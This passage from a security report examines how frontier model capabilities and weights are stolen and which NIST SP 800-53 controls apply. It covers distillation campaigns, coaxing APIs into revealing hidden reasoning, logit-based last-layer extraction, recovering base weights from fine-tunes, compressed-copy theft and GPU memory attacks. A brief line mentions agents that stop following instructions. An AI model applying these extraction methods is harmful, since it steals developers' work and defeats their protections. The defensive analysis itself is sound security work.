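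The accused have rejected the accusations. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek was first accused in early 2025, that a rebuttal followed the same year, and that the accusation has since resurfaced. When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI has blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of the July campaign, but Johnson found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI declined to give more "for security reasons". The American companies have not put their evidence before a court either. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance, interviewed for Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), said they chose lobbying over lawsuits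 because the law in both countries is unclear.

Independent experiments suggest that distillation provides more of a head start than a finished model. Javaheri and colleagues trained a range of small models on mathematics problems, using distillation, reinforcement learning or both. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Their explanation is that a distilled model tries a wider range of approaches, including some bad ones, so it is more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful approaches more common. The models trained with both methods had at most 3 billion weights, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for a leading model.

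The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the American models' answers helped either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but 150,000 good examples could still make a real difference to a particular skill. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 into smaller models. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the accused companies could do.

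Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects companies that build on distillation to suffer as developers get better at detecting and blocking it. His prediction, made in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), depends on whether those defenses work.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers withhold this text because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections, which make it much richer training material than the final answers (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Customers of the main APIs get a summary instead. They may also get the full reasoning in encrypted form, which their software sends back so that the model can continue a long task.

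The encrypted copy of the reasoning turned out to be a weakness. In July 2026, a group of users got OpenAI's models to reproduce hidden reasoning as readable text. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they did this by manipulating the models, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) described a similar method that also affected Anthropic and Google. The paper notes that an attacker might collect encrypted reasoning that other customers had paid for and use a cheaper model to recover the text. A developer that monitors only its most capable model might then miss the attempt.

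After OpenAI responded with protections, the security company Xint found that a feature for compressing long conversations could still expose the hidden reasoning. Mascellino reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23, 2026, and paid Xint a $6,000 reward. Xint did not train a student model on the reasoning it recovered, so it did not show how useful that reasoning would have been.

OpenAI has since made extraction much harder. In the company's own tests, attempts to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% (DoNews, 2026, *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降*). At 0.9%, a million attempts would still yield about 9,000 pieces of reasoning, so the developer also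 has to detect the attempts and stop them.

Completely hiding a model's chain of reasoning may not prevent copying if customers still get a summary. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, then trained a student on the result. The expanded text needed to be about as useful for learning as the original reasoning, but it didn't have to match it. After further reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as one trained on the complete reasoning. The researchers obtained usable summaries from Claude, GPT and Gemini models and told all three companies before publishing.

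OpenAI found the opposite in its own experiment, which O'Shei also describes. Student models that learned coding and defensive security from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and a different subject, and Javaheri and colleagues expanded their summaries first. Hiding the reasoning probably means a distiller needs more time and computing power, and a rival with plenty of both can make up at least part of the difference.

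Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. For example, a company that sees the reasoning in time could stop an agent from deleting the wrong database. When someone edits an earlier message, one of OpenAI's new protections also discards the reasoning that came after it, which affects customers who edit for ordinary reasons.

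### Altering answers, checking identities and linking accounts

A developer can also try to make its model's answers bad for training other models. One well-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's word choices to try to harm a student trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues tested it with a small teacher and an even smaller student at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that used to solve 80 problems out of 100 would then solve 72, 56 or about 11.

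The students got worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. Earlier tests made such defenses look better because they measured the student right after distillation, whereas a serious competitor would keep training it.

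NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which would leave most customers unaffected. But an honest customer who is wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without knowing it, and might use them in a medical or engineering project. After a refusal or a ban, the customer would at least know that something is wrong. The agencies' description of the companies' quality checks also suggests that a careful distiller would notice the change and switch accounts.

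A watermark might help the developer prove later where a student's training data came from, but it doesn't stop the copying. The developer uses a secret key to favor certain words slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. A student trained on enough of this text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. A competitor can weaken the pattern by having another model rephrase the answers, and grades contain too little text to carry a watermark.

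Identity checks happen earlier, when a customer opens an account. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which distillers had exploited most often. Legitimate students and small companies must also pass these checks, and some will lack the documents or give up. A reseller can pass the checks and then sell access to anyone.

Examining many accounts together is more promising. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The request looks ordinary on its own, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. If a developer can link just 100 accounts that average 667 exchanges each, it has 66,700 exchanges to check for repeated structure and a narrow range of subjects. A software company with 100 programmers might send as many requests,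 but they would probably be much more varied. Javaheri and colleagues also suggest that evaluating requests in batches could work better than changing individual answers.

Linking accounts takes time, though. In the July case, Johnson reports, OpenAI traced the first activity to July 1 and fully stopped the campaign on July 28. By then the number of suspicious users had grown from 4,000 to 15,000 in about three days. Even a small error rate also causes a lot of harm when a service has so many customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It will flag about 21,600 distillers and nearly 10,000 honest customers. The developer needs human reviewers and an appeals process to avoid cutting off thousands of businesses by mistake.

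### What the controls require

For the purposes of SP 800-53, a distillation campaign has four steps: get accounts, send prompts, collect the answers and train the student model on them. The last step happens on the competitor's own machines. The first three use the service as the developer intended, except that the accounts use false identities and the purpose is to copy the model.

| Control | In the High baseline? | What it requires | Effect on a campaign |
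|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Yes | Approve accounts, monitor their use and review them | Each account looks like a normal customer's |
| AC-10, concurrent sessions | Yes | Limit how many sessions an account has open at once | The competitor opens more accounts |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Yes | Detect attacks and identify unauthorized use | Can work if the developer defines patterns across accounts |
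| AC-23, data mining protection | No | Detect and protect against unauthorized data mining | Useful techniques, but NIST wrote it for databases |
| AU-13, monitoring for disclosure | No | Search public sources for leaked information | Finds a copy only after it exists |

AC-2 assumes that an organization knows its users, as an employer knows its staff. But a public service approves accounts automatically, and users may give false names. IA-12, which is also in the High baseline, requires evidence of users' identities, but the organization chooses how much assurance its system needs. At any level of assurance, a reseller with genuine documents is an authorized user. Monitoring for atypical use under AC-2(12) would not flag an account that sends four prompts in two days.

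NIST states in its discussion of AC-10 that the control does not cover one person who uses several accounts, which is how a distillation campaign works.

AC-23 (Data Mining Protection) is the closest match in the catalog. NIST's suggested techniques include limiting the number and frequency of queries, limiting the types of responses, and sending alerts about unusual queries. Developers use versions of all of these against distillation. However, the control applies to "data storage objects" that the organization selects, and NIST's examples are database records and fields. A competitor who asks a model to fix bugs isn't searching a database. The developer could select "the model, as customers reach it through the API", although an assessor might reasonably object that this isn't a storage object. The developer would also have to define unauthorized data mining by the pattern of queries, since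 each query comes from someone with permission to ask it.

SI-4 is more flexible because it covers unauthorized use of the whole system and lets the organization decide how to identify that use. The developer could specify groups of accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or near-identical prompts, and limit each group's combined requests for one kind of skill. None of those values would make sense for a payroll database. The verdict for a campaign run through many coordinated accounts is therefore "needs tailoring". The developer can fill in the blanks in SI-4 and add AC-23, but an organization that implements both with ordinary values will have almost no protection.

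In NIST's draft on AI data centers, Guo and Tomlinson address the problem directly, writing that data centers hosting a model "must strive to detect and mitigate" distillation. (They also call it model extraction, the name RAND uses for parameter extraction.) They recognize that the attacker may send legitimate queries, and they recommend logging all queries and answers and using AI to evaluate prompts before the model responds. An assessor can check whether the logs exist but would have trouble deciding whether a company has made enough effort. Evaluating prompts one at a time would also let through prompts like Anthropic's data analyst example. The logs are more useful because the developer can search them for patterns across accounts, but they also create a large store of customers' private questions that the developer must protect.

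Customers have no permission to read a model's hidden reasoning, however, so a leak of it is an ordinary failure to restrict information. AC-4 (information flow) and SI-2 (fixing flaws) are both in the High baseline and apply much as they would to a payroll system that shows one employee another's salary. The verdict for this part of the threat is "covered", even though OpenAI needed more than one attempt to close the leak.

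AU-13 could help a developer discover a copy after it has been made. Its enhancement AU-13(3) requires an organization to check whether outsiders are replicating its information. The developer might test a rival's newly published model and find that it sometimes gives the name of the developer's model as its own. This is suggestive at best, since the internet is full of text written by well-known models, and the rival's model could pick up the habit from that text without any deliberate copying. By then, other people have also downloaded the rival's model.

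A competitor can obtain a model's answers without using the developer's service. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some of the companies in Anthropic's September report bought transcripts of other users' conversations from resellers. The original users may have been honest customers with varied questions, whose behavior would not have looked like distillation. Once a customer has an answer, the developer has no technical control over who else reads it or trains on it. The verdict for resold answers is therefore "out of reach".

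## Stealing part of a model: output layers, adapters and compressed copies

A distiller copies what a model can do without getting any of its weights. Other thieves get real weights. They may compute the model's last layer from its answers, or take an adapter or a copy of the model compressed to a fraction of its normal size. A developer that writes "the model weights" in a security plan probably has a different file in mind.

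### How scores reveal the last layer

A language model picks each token in two stages. First, most of its layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer then multiplies the hidden state, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score (or logit) for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = Wh

Parameter extraction exploits the fact that a model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, for example, produces 100,000 scores from only 8,192 numbers.

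Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, and send it three prompts.

| Token | Weights in the last layer | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The hidden states for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). Token D's score for the second prompt, for example, is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The attacker sees only the scores, but in that table the third column is twice the first plus the second. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, because a hidden state with two numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent columns in a table is its rank, which here is 2, the same as the width of the hidden state.

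For a real model, the attacker collects scores for more prompts until the rank stops rising. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the attacker measures how much each new direction contributes and looks for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open models and got the width right or nearly right for five. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768 but was measured at 757 because it effectively uses only that many dimensions.

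An attacker can also recover most of the last layer from the scores. In the toy case, the first two columns of scores equal WG, where G is a two-by-two table whose columns are the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker can't learn G from any number of queries to the toy model. A model whose last layer is WG and whose earlier layers produce G⁻¹h would give the same scores, since (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. The attacker therefore gets the layer only up to a linear transformation. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, the layer has 819 million weights and G has 67.1 million unknown numbers, about 8% as many.

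### The attacks of 2024

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned a score for every token. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens, to make particular words more or less likely.

Together, these two features were enough to recover the tokens' relative scores. Suppose the attacker adds a bias of 100 to an unlikely token, and its log-probability is now 85 above that of the normally most likely token. Without the bias, the unlikely token's score must be 15 below the other's. Each query can compare four tokens with the normally most likely one, so a full list of 100,000 scores takes 25,000 queries. To find only the width, the attacker needs the scores of slightly more tokens than the width.

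OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who were working on the same idea at the same time, estimated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096 and that such an attack costs under $1,000. They were less concerned about the leak, because customers can use it to check which model a company is serving and whether the company has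 changed it without telling them.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. The researchers had suggested several defenses, such as refusing queries that use both biases and log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. A developer can also add small random components to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is, and the researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

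The changes happened gradually. In mid-2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's API as accepting biases and returning the top token's log-probability. A year later, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers had stopped accepting biases and returned only the log-probability of the generated token.

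### What later work adds

Ellis and colleagues showed that an attacker can find the model's width even under these restrictions. Without biases, an attacker learns a token's log-probability only when the model outputs that token. The researchers therefore wrote prompts from odd mixtures of characters, such as emoji, Braille and Hebrew, which make a model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They sent each prompt up to a million times, kept the tokens that appeared across many prompts, and analyzed the resulting table of log-probabilities.

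On 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, the researchers' estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. The attack typically needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. That is 12 to 190 times as expensive as the attack with biases, and it recovers no weights. By also timing the responses, the researchers estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights, with an average error of about 53% for models above 3 billion weights.

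An API that still accepts biases has another leak, even if it returns only the chosen token. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so an attacker normally can't learn that amount. But computers round the sum of a score and a bias, and they round larger numbers more coarsely. A calculator that keeps four digits can store 9.998 + 0.001 exactly, but it rounds 10.01 + 0.001 back to 10.01. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, chose biases that pushed two tokens' scores across a point where rounding becomes coarser, and observed which token the model chose. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and the attacker knows roughly where the scores lie, this recovers both original scores in at most 52 queries.

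Researchers also extracted the whole last layer of a small model (512 tokens, width 64) up to a linear transformation. A provider can hide the amount common to all the scores by subtracting the highest score from the others before adding the bias. But an attacker could still use biases to find the differences between scores, so removing biases is the more complete defense.

An attacker can, in principle, learn more about G. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the scores on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Finding the exact ellipsoid eliminates about half of the unknown numbers in G. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found it for a model with 1 million weights. They estimated that the queries alone would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo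 and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the larger model, their method would then take thousands of years to calculate the ellipsoid.

Theorists have begun to study how to extract more than the last layer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights, which lie deeper in the model, from its outputs. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extend the low-rank idea from single tokens to whole sequences and give algorithms for learning a model from queries. Those algorithms need scores for any text the learner chooses, which is more than commercial APIs now provide, so they are a good reason not to restore the API features that providers have removed.

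For now, a thief can do little with one layer. In the trillion-parameter model, 819 million weights would be less than 0.1% of the total, and the last layer is useless without the layers that compute the hidden state. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. The width does give a competitor a clue to the model's size. But the researchers estimated that stealing the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost $2,000. At 1.5 cents per thousand tokens, the same money would buy about 67,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, and someone distilling the model could do far more with those.

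### Adapters

An adapter is a much better target. The most popular way to make one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a table of weights W directly, the developer leaves it alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. Each holds 131,072 numbers, so the adapter needs 262,144 numbers for this table, about 0.4% as many as W. At two bytes per number, the 1-gigabyte adapter in the running example can hold about 1,900 pairs of this size.

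A stolen adapter's value depends on whether the thief can get the base model. The developer in the example keeps its base model secret, so the adapter alone is of limited use. If another company starts from an open model, which anyone can download, and spends heavily on expert data to fine-tune it, everything secret about its product is in the adapter. A thief who takes that one gigabyte can download the rest. *VeilTune* (2026) addresses this situation, where the base model is public and the owner wants to hide the adapter even from a partner who supplies the training data.

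Merging the adapter into the base model and deleting the small file doesn't prevent the adapter from being stolen. If the base model is public, a thief can subtract its weights W from the merged weights W′ to get the adapter's update, W′ − W = BA, apart from rounding. A thief already inside the company's network can do this there and copy out a gigabyte instead of a terabyte.

Disguising the merged weights doesn't work well either. Some defenses scramble them by multiplying them by a secret matrix P, which the owner can compensate for. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) explains why this fails when the base model is public. The change from fine-tuning is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights, so the scrambled file is almost the same as a scrambled copy of the base. The attacker compares it with the public base, works out how to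 reverse P, and recovers the fine-tuned weights.

Conversely, an attacker can steal a secret base model by recovering it from its fine-tuned versions. Suppose the developer gives several customers complete merged models, each fine-tuned with LoRA for a different job. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone who collects enough of these models can reconstruct their shared base. The method first averages the models to estimate the base. It subtracts this estimate from each model and keeps only the strongest low-rank part of the difference as an estimate of that model's adapter. It then subtracts the estimated adapters from the models, averages the results to get a better estimate of the base, and repeats.

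Five fine-tuned versions from an online marketplace were enough to recover the base weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion almost perfectly. Recovering the language model Mistral-7B took 8 or 12 versions, depending on the kind of fine-tuning, and less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The recovered base model lacked the safety training that the fine-tuning had added. The attacker needs the weights of each version, so customers with only API access can't do this.

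In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense against their method for recovering weights. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *LoREnc*, where they still treated the 2024 method as the best available. Their defense removes the strongest components of the base weights before customers receive the model, and puts those components into the adapters of authorized customers. The base model then produces nonsense by itself, and the 2024 method could not recover the original weights.

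Most of these tests used one old version of Stable Diffusion, and the protection was incomplete. On a measure of how well images match their captions, the original model scored 0.267 and the damaged one 0.118. An attacker who retrained the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised its score to 0.231. The defense also makes each adapter more valuable to a thief, because the adapter now contains the part missing from the base model. Ahn and colleagues therefore encrypt the adapters and rely on secure hardware to protect the keys.

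### Compressed copies

Smaller copies of a model are cheaper to run, so developers make them, and a thief may not need to compress the model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning deletes some of the weights. The 1-terabyte example model would shrink to 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and 250 gigabytes at 2 bits.

Large models lose very little performance when their weights are compressed to 4 bits each. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the developers of a family of open models, reports an average loss on standard tests of 0.6 points for their 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The tests used short prompts, so the loss could be larger on long documents. Small models can lose more, and the loss depends on the task. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 1.3 points lower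 on a test of general knowledge and 3.8 points lower on school mathematics.

Below 4 bits, the damage from compression depends heavily on the method. *CompressionBench* (2026) had AI coding agents compress a 27-billion-parameter model and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose by about 3% in a 4-bit version and by 117% in a 2-bit version. *GSQ* (2026) did far less damage when it cut most of the weights of Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, from 4 bits to 2. The smaller version scored close to the original on one mathematics test, slightly better on another and on coding, and worse on difficult science questions. This result is the most relevant to the example developer, whose model is the same size.

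Even a copy that looks badly damaged may be useful to someone who can check its answers. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reduced a 27-billion-parameter model to 1 bit per weight. The compressed model was much less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the set of problems it could solve with repeated attempts shrank much less. A thief who wants to find software bugs can run the model 50 times and test every result.

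A thief can also train a stolen compressed copy further to repair damage from the compression. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on another billion tokens. It lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. Random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. The researchers call this 16-fold compression because they started from a larger format. Compressing the 8-bit example model to the same number of bits per weight would shrink it sevenfold, to about 144 gigabytes. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might remain usable after 160-fold compression, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test what the model could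 do.

Pruning, which removes parts of a model, suits a thief who wants only one skill. Many large models contain subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half of the experts from two coding models and found no measurable loss on the main coding test, with nearly all of the damage falling on other abilities. The best way to choose which experts to remove differed between the two models, so a thief would have to experiment or take a version that the developer had already pruned.

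RAND expected the large size of model weights to make theft easier to notice. Size protects an adapter much less than the full serving file, so any limit on outgoing data has to account for the smaller files.

### Naming the derived files

The High baseline of SP 800-53 includes controls for inventory (CM-8), categorization (RA-2), access (AC-3) and stored data (SC-28). These controls can protect adapters and compressed copies as well as they protect the main file, if the developer knows the adapters and copies exist and says they matter.

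CM-8 requires an inventory of system components but lets the organization decide how detailed it should be. NIST mainly has hardware, software and firmware in mind, so a developer could pass with a list of servers and programs that leaves out the weights. CM-12, also in the High baseline, fits better because it requires the organization to record where chosen information is stored and who has access to it. A company tracking payroll records can find stray copies by searching its disks for names and salaries. Stray copies of weights are harder to find, because a 4-bit copy has a different checksum (a short code for recognizing an exact file) from the original, and an adapter looks like any other file of numbers.

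The most reliable solution is to have the software that creates a derived file record it immediately. The entry for an adapter might give its location, its owner, its base model, whether that base is public, and a deletion date. If the developer gives merged models to customers, the entry should also give the number of different versions each customer has, since five or eight may be enough to reconstruct the base.

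RA-2 requires an organization to assign the harm rating that determines its baseline. Someone who judges by size might give a 1-gigabyte adapter a low rating, although it could be the company's only secret. A sensible rule is to give a derived file the same rating as the complete model until tests show it has lost the abilities that made the model sensitive. Those tests should allow repeated attempts, given what a 1-bit copy can still do.

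AC-3 enforces whatever permissions the organization has approved, even if they restrict the serving file but let every engineer read the folder of compression experiments. SC-28 has a blank for the information to be protected at rest, and the organization has to name the derived files there as well.

| Control | What the developer should specify |
|---|---|
| CM-8 and CM-12 | Every adapter, merged model, and quantized or pruned copy, with its location and its parent model |
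| RA-2 | The parent model's rating for each derived file, unless tests justify a lower one |
| AC-3 | Separate permission to read each kind of derived file, including experimental ones |
| SC-28 | All of these files by type, so that encryption covers new ones automatically |

General advice on protecting weights can leave the same gap. In a separate list of controls for AI systems, RAND recommends encrypting model weights, restricting access to them and keeping a central inventory of "production ML models". The list doesn't mention adapters or compressed copies. A developer could follow it exactly and still leave out of the inventory an adapter still in testing, or a 2-bit copy that an engineer made and forgot about.

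Stolen adapters and compressed copies therefore fall under "needs tailoring". Existing controls and products can handle these files, but they will not find them or rate them correctly if configured with the values that work for payroll records.

Parameter extraction is different because there is no file to name. The attacker computes the last layer on their own machine from the API's normal answers, so encryption doesn't help, and the queries are all authorized, so AC-3 doesn't block them. The attack depends on which features the API offers. CM-7, in the High baseline, requires an organization to restrict functions that its system doesn't need. A developer can include token biases among the restricted functions, or at least their use together with log-probabilities, and an assessor can check the restriction by sending a query that asks for both. The verdict here is also "needs tailoring",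 because CM-7 is usually applied to things like unused network ports.

If customers need both features, the developer has to watch for the attack. An attacker who applies one bias after another across the whole vocabulary makes millions of unusual queries, which should be easier to spot than those used for distillation. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can spread the queries over many accounts and that people have often evaded this kind of detection.

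A competitor can still estimate a model's total size from ordinary answers. Ellis and colleagues describe a method that tests a model on obscure facts, which it can get right only by having memorized them, and compares its results with those of open models whose size is public. The developer can't prevent this kind of rough estimate while the model answers factual questions.

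## Weights exposed in accelerator memory and inference servers

An attacker who reaches the machines that run a model can try to take all of its weights at once. The developer probably encrypts the weights on disk and when sending them over a network. But the chips need unencrypted weights to calculate with, so every machine that serves customers holds a readable copy for as long as the service runs.

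### Where the weights are readable

When the service for the trillion-parameter model starts, each server fetches the encrypted file and decrypts it in host memory, the memory used by the server's main processor (CPU). The host then copies the weights to the accelerators over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and other devices in a computer. The weights stay there, and the accelerators read them again for every token they produce. Each accelerator holds at most a tenth of the model, so the accelerators also exchange data over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Much of that traffic is intermediate results, but it can include parts of the model.

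Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains why weights can't simply stay encrypted during calculation. The chip needs direct access to their values to multiply them by other numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but it isn't mature enough for the size and speed of modern models.

| Place | Ordinary server | NVIDIA server in confidential mode |
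|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Readable | Encrypted |
| PCIe | Readable | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Unencrypted, but the chip blocks outside access |
| NVLink | Readable | Encrypted |

Confidential mode is NVIDIA's version of confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data in use from the rest of the machine. The table's entry for accelerator memory comes from *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which says that encrypting this memory would slow every calculation too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected in GPU memory, which is consistent with the table if the protection works by blocking access.

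Inference servers are in some ways an easier target than training clusters. Jain and colleagues note that weights change constantly during training, which usually happens in a few tightly managed clusters. Inference servers hold the same finished weights for long periods, often in another company's building, so an attacker can collect pieces over many days and combine them. Serving software also puts the weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins without any labels.

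### Leaks between programs that share an accelerator

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm didn't clear one program's data from local memory, a small, fast working area, before the next program used it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the next program could read about 5.5 megabytes at a time, or 181 megabytes over a single query to a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers used the leftover data to reconstruct a language model's answer to another user.

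The researchers recovered the user's data, but not the model. The hidden state that enters the last layer fit in local memory, so they could steal all of it. The layer's table of weights was too large to steal in full, so the attack worked only if the victim was running an open model whose weights the attacker could download. Against a secret model, an attacker would have obtained fragments of the weights and would have had no easy way to turn the hidden state into text.

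By February 2024, Apple had fixed the flaw in its newest chips, and Qualcomm and the GPU maker Imagination had released updates. AMD was still looking for a solution. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs didn't have the flaw. Users of an unpatched GPU could protect themselves by having their programs clear local memory before finishing, but the code that uses local memory is often deep inside third-party libraries.

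Guo and Tomlinson warn that a shared accelerator may fail to clear its main memory, which holds the weights, as well as its local memory before serving the next customer. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) found that even designs for protected GPUs often overlooked clearing main memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, came much closer to stealing a model. They ran an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. The program used Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in the next row. It flipped bits in the page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. The program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including another program's cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model.

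The researchers used the weights only to identify which family the model belonged to, but the same access would have let them copy the rest. They were also able to take full control of the host computer from the GPU, because NVIDIA's driver accepted values from the GPU without checking them. They found this flaw in dozens of places in the driver.

The attack works only on GPUs with error-correcting memory (ECC) turned off. Turning ECC on is the simplest fix, but it uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. They warn that ECC may not stop later versions of the attack, because similar attacks on CPU memory have bypassed it. A better fix would be to keep page tables away from users' data, which NVIDIA could do in its driver. NVIDIA told the researchers that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

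Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same accelerator as the model. The example developer's customers can send only text, and the developer has little reason to share its accelerators with strangers. The chips that serve large models also use a different kind of memory, HBM, in which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when Lin and colleagues wrote their paper. The risk is greater for a small company that rents part of a GPU to run its own fine-tuned model.

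### Hosts, serving software and firmware

An attacker who controls the host's operating system can read model weights from accelerator memory without exploiting a flaw in the accelerator. On an ordinary server, the driver that manages the accelerator runs on the host and can read all of the accelerator's memory, and whoever controls the operating system controls the driver. The attacker could be an intruder or, if the developer rents the server, an administrator at the cloud company. The same person could also copy the decrypted weights as they pass through host memory at startup. Preventing this requires hardware that blocks the host from reading the weights, because the attacker could turn off any software protection.

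The serving program must also be able to read the weights. An outsider who exploits a flaw to run code inside the program can read them too, and isolating the program from the host doesn't prevent this because the attacker's code is already inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the Linux kernel, Docker (a common system for packaging software), PyTorch and TensorFlow as software whose flaws would put protected weights at risk. A bug in the code that reads incoming data could be enough to expose them. The two companies recommend starting with an empty software package, adding only the libraries the service needs, and auditing those.

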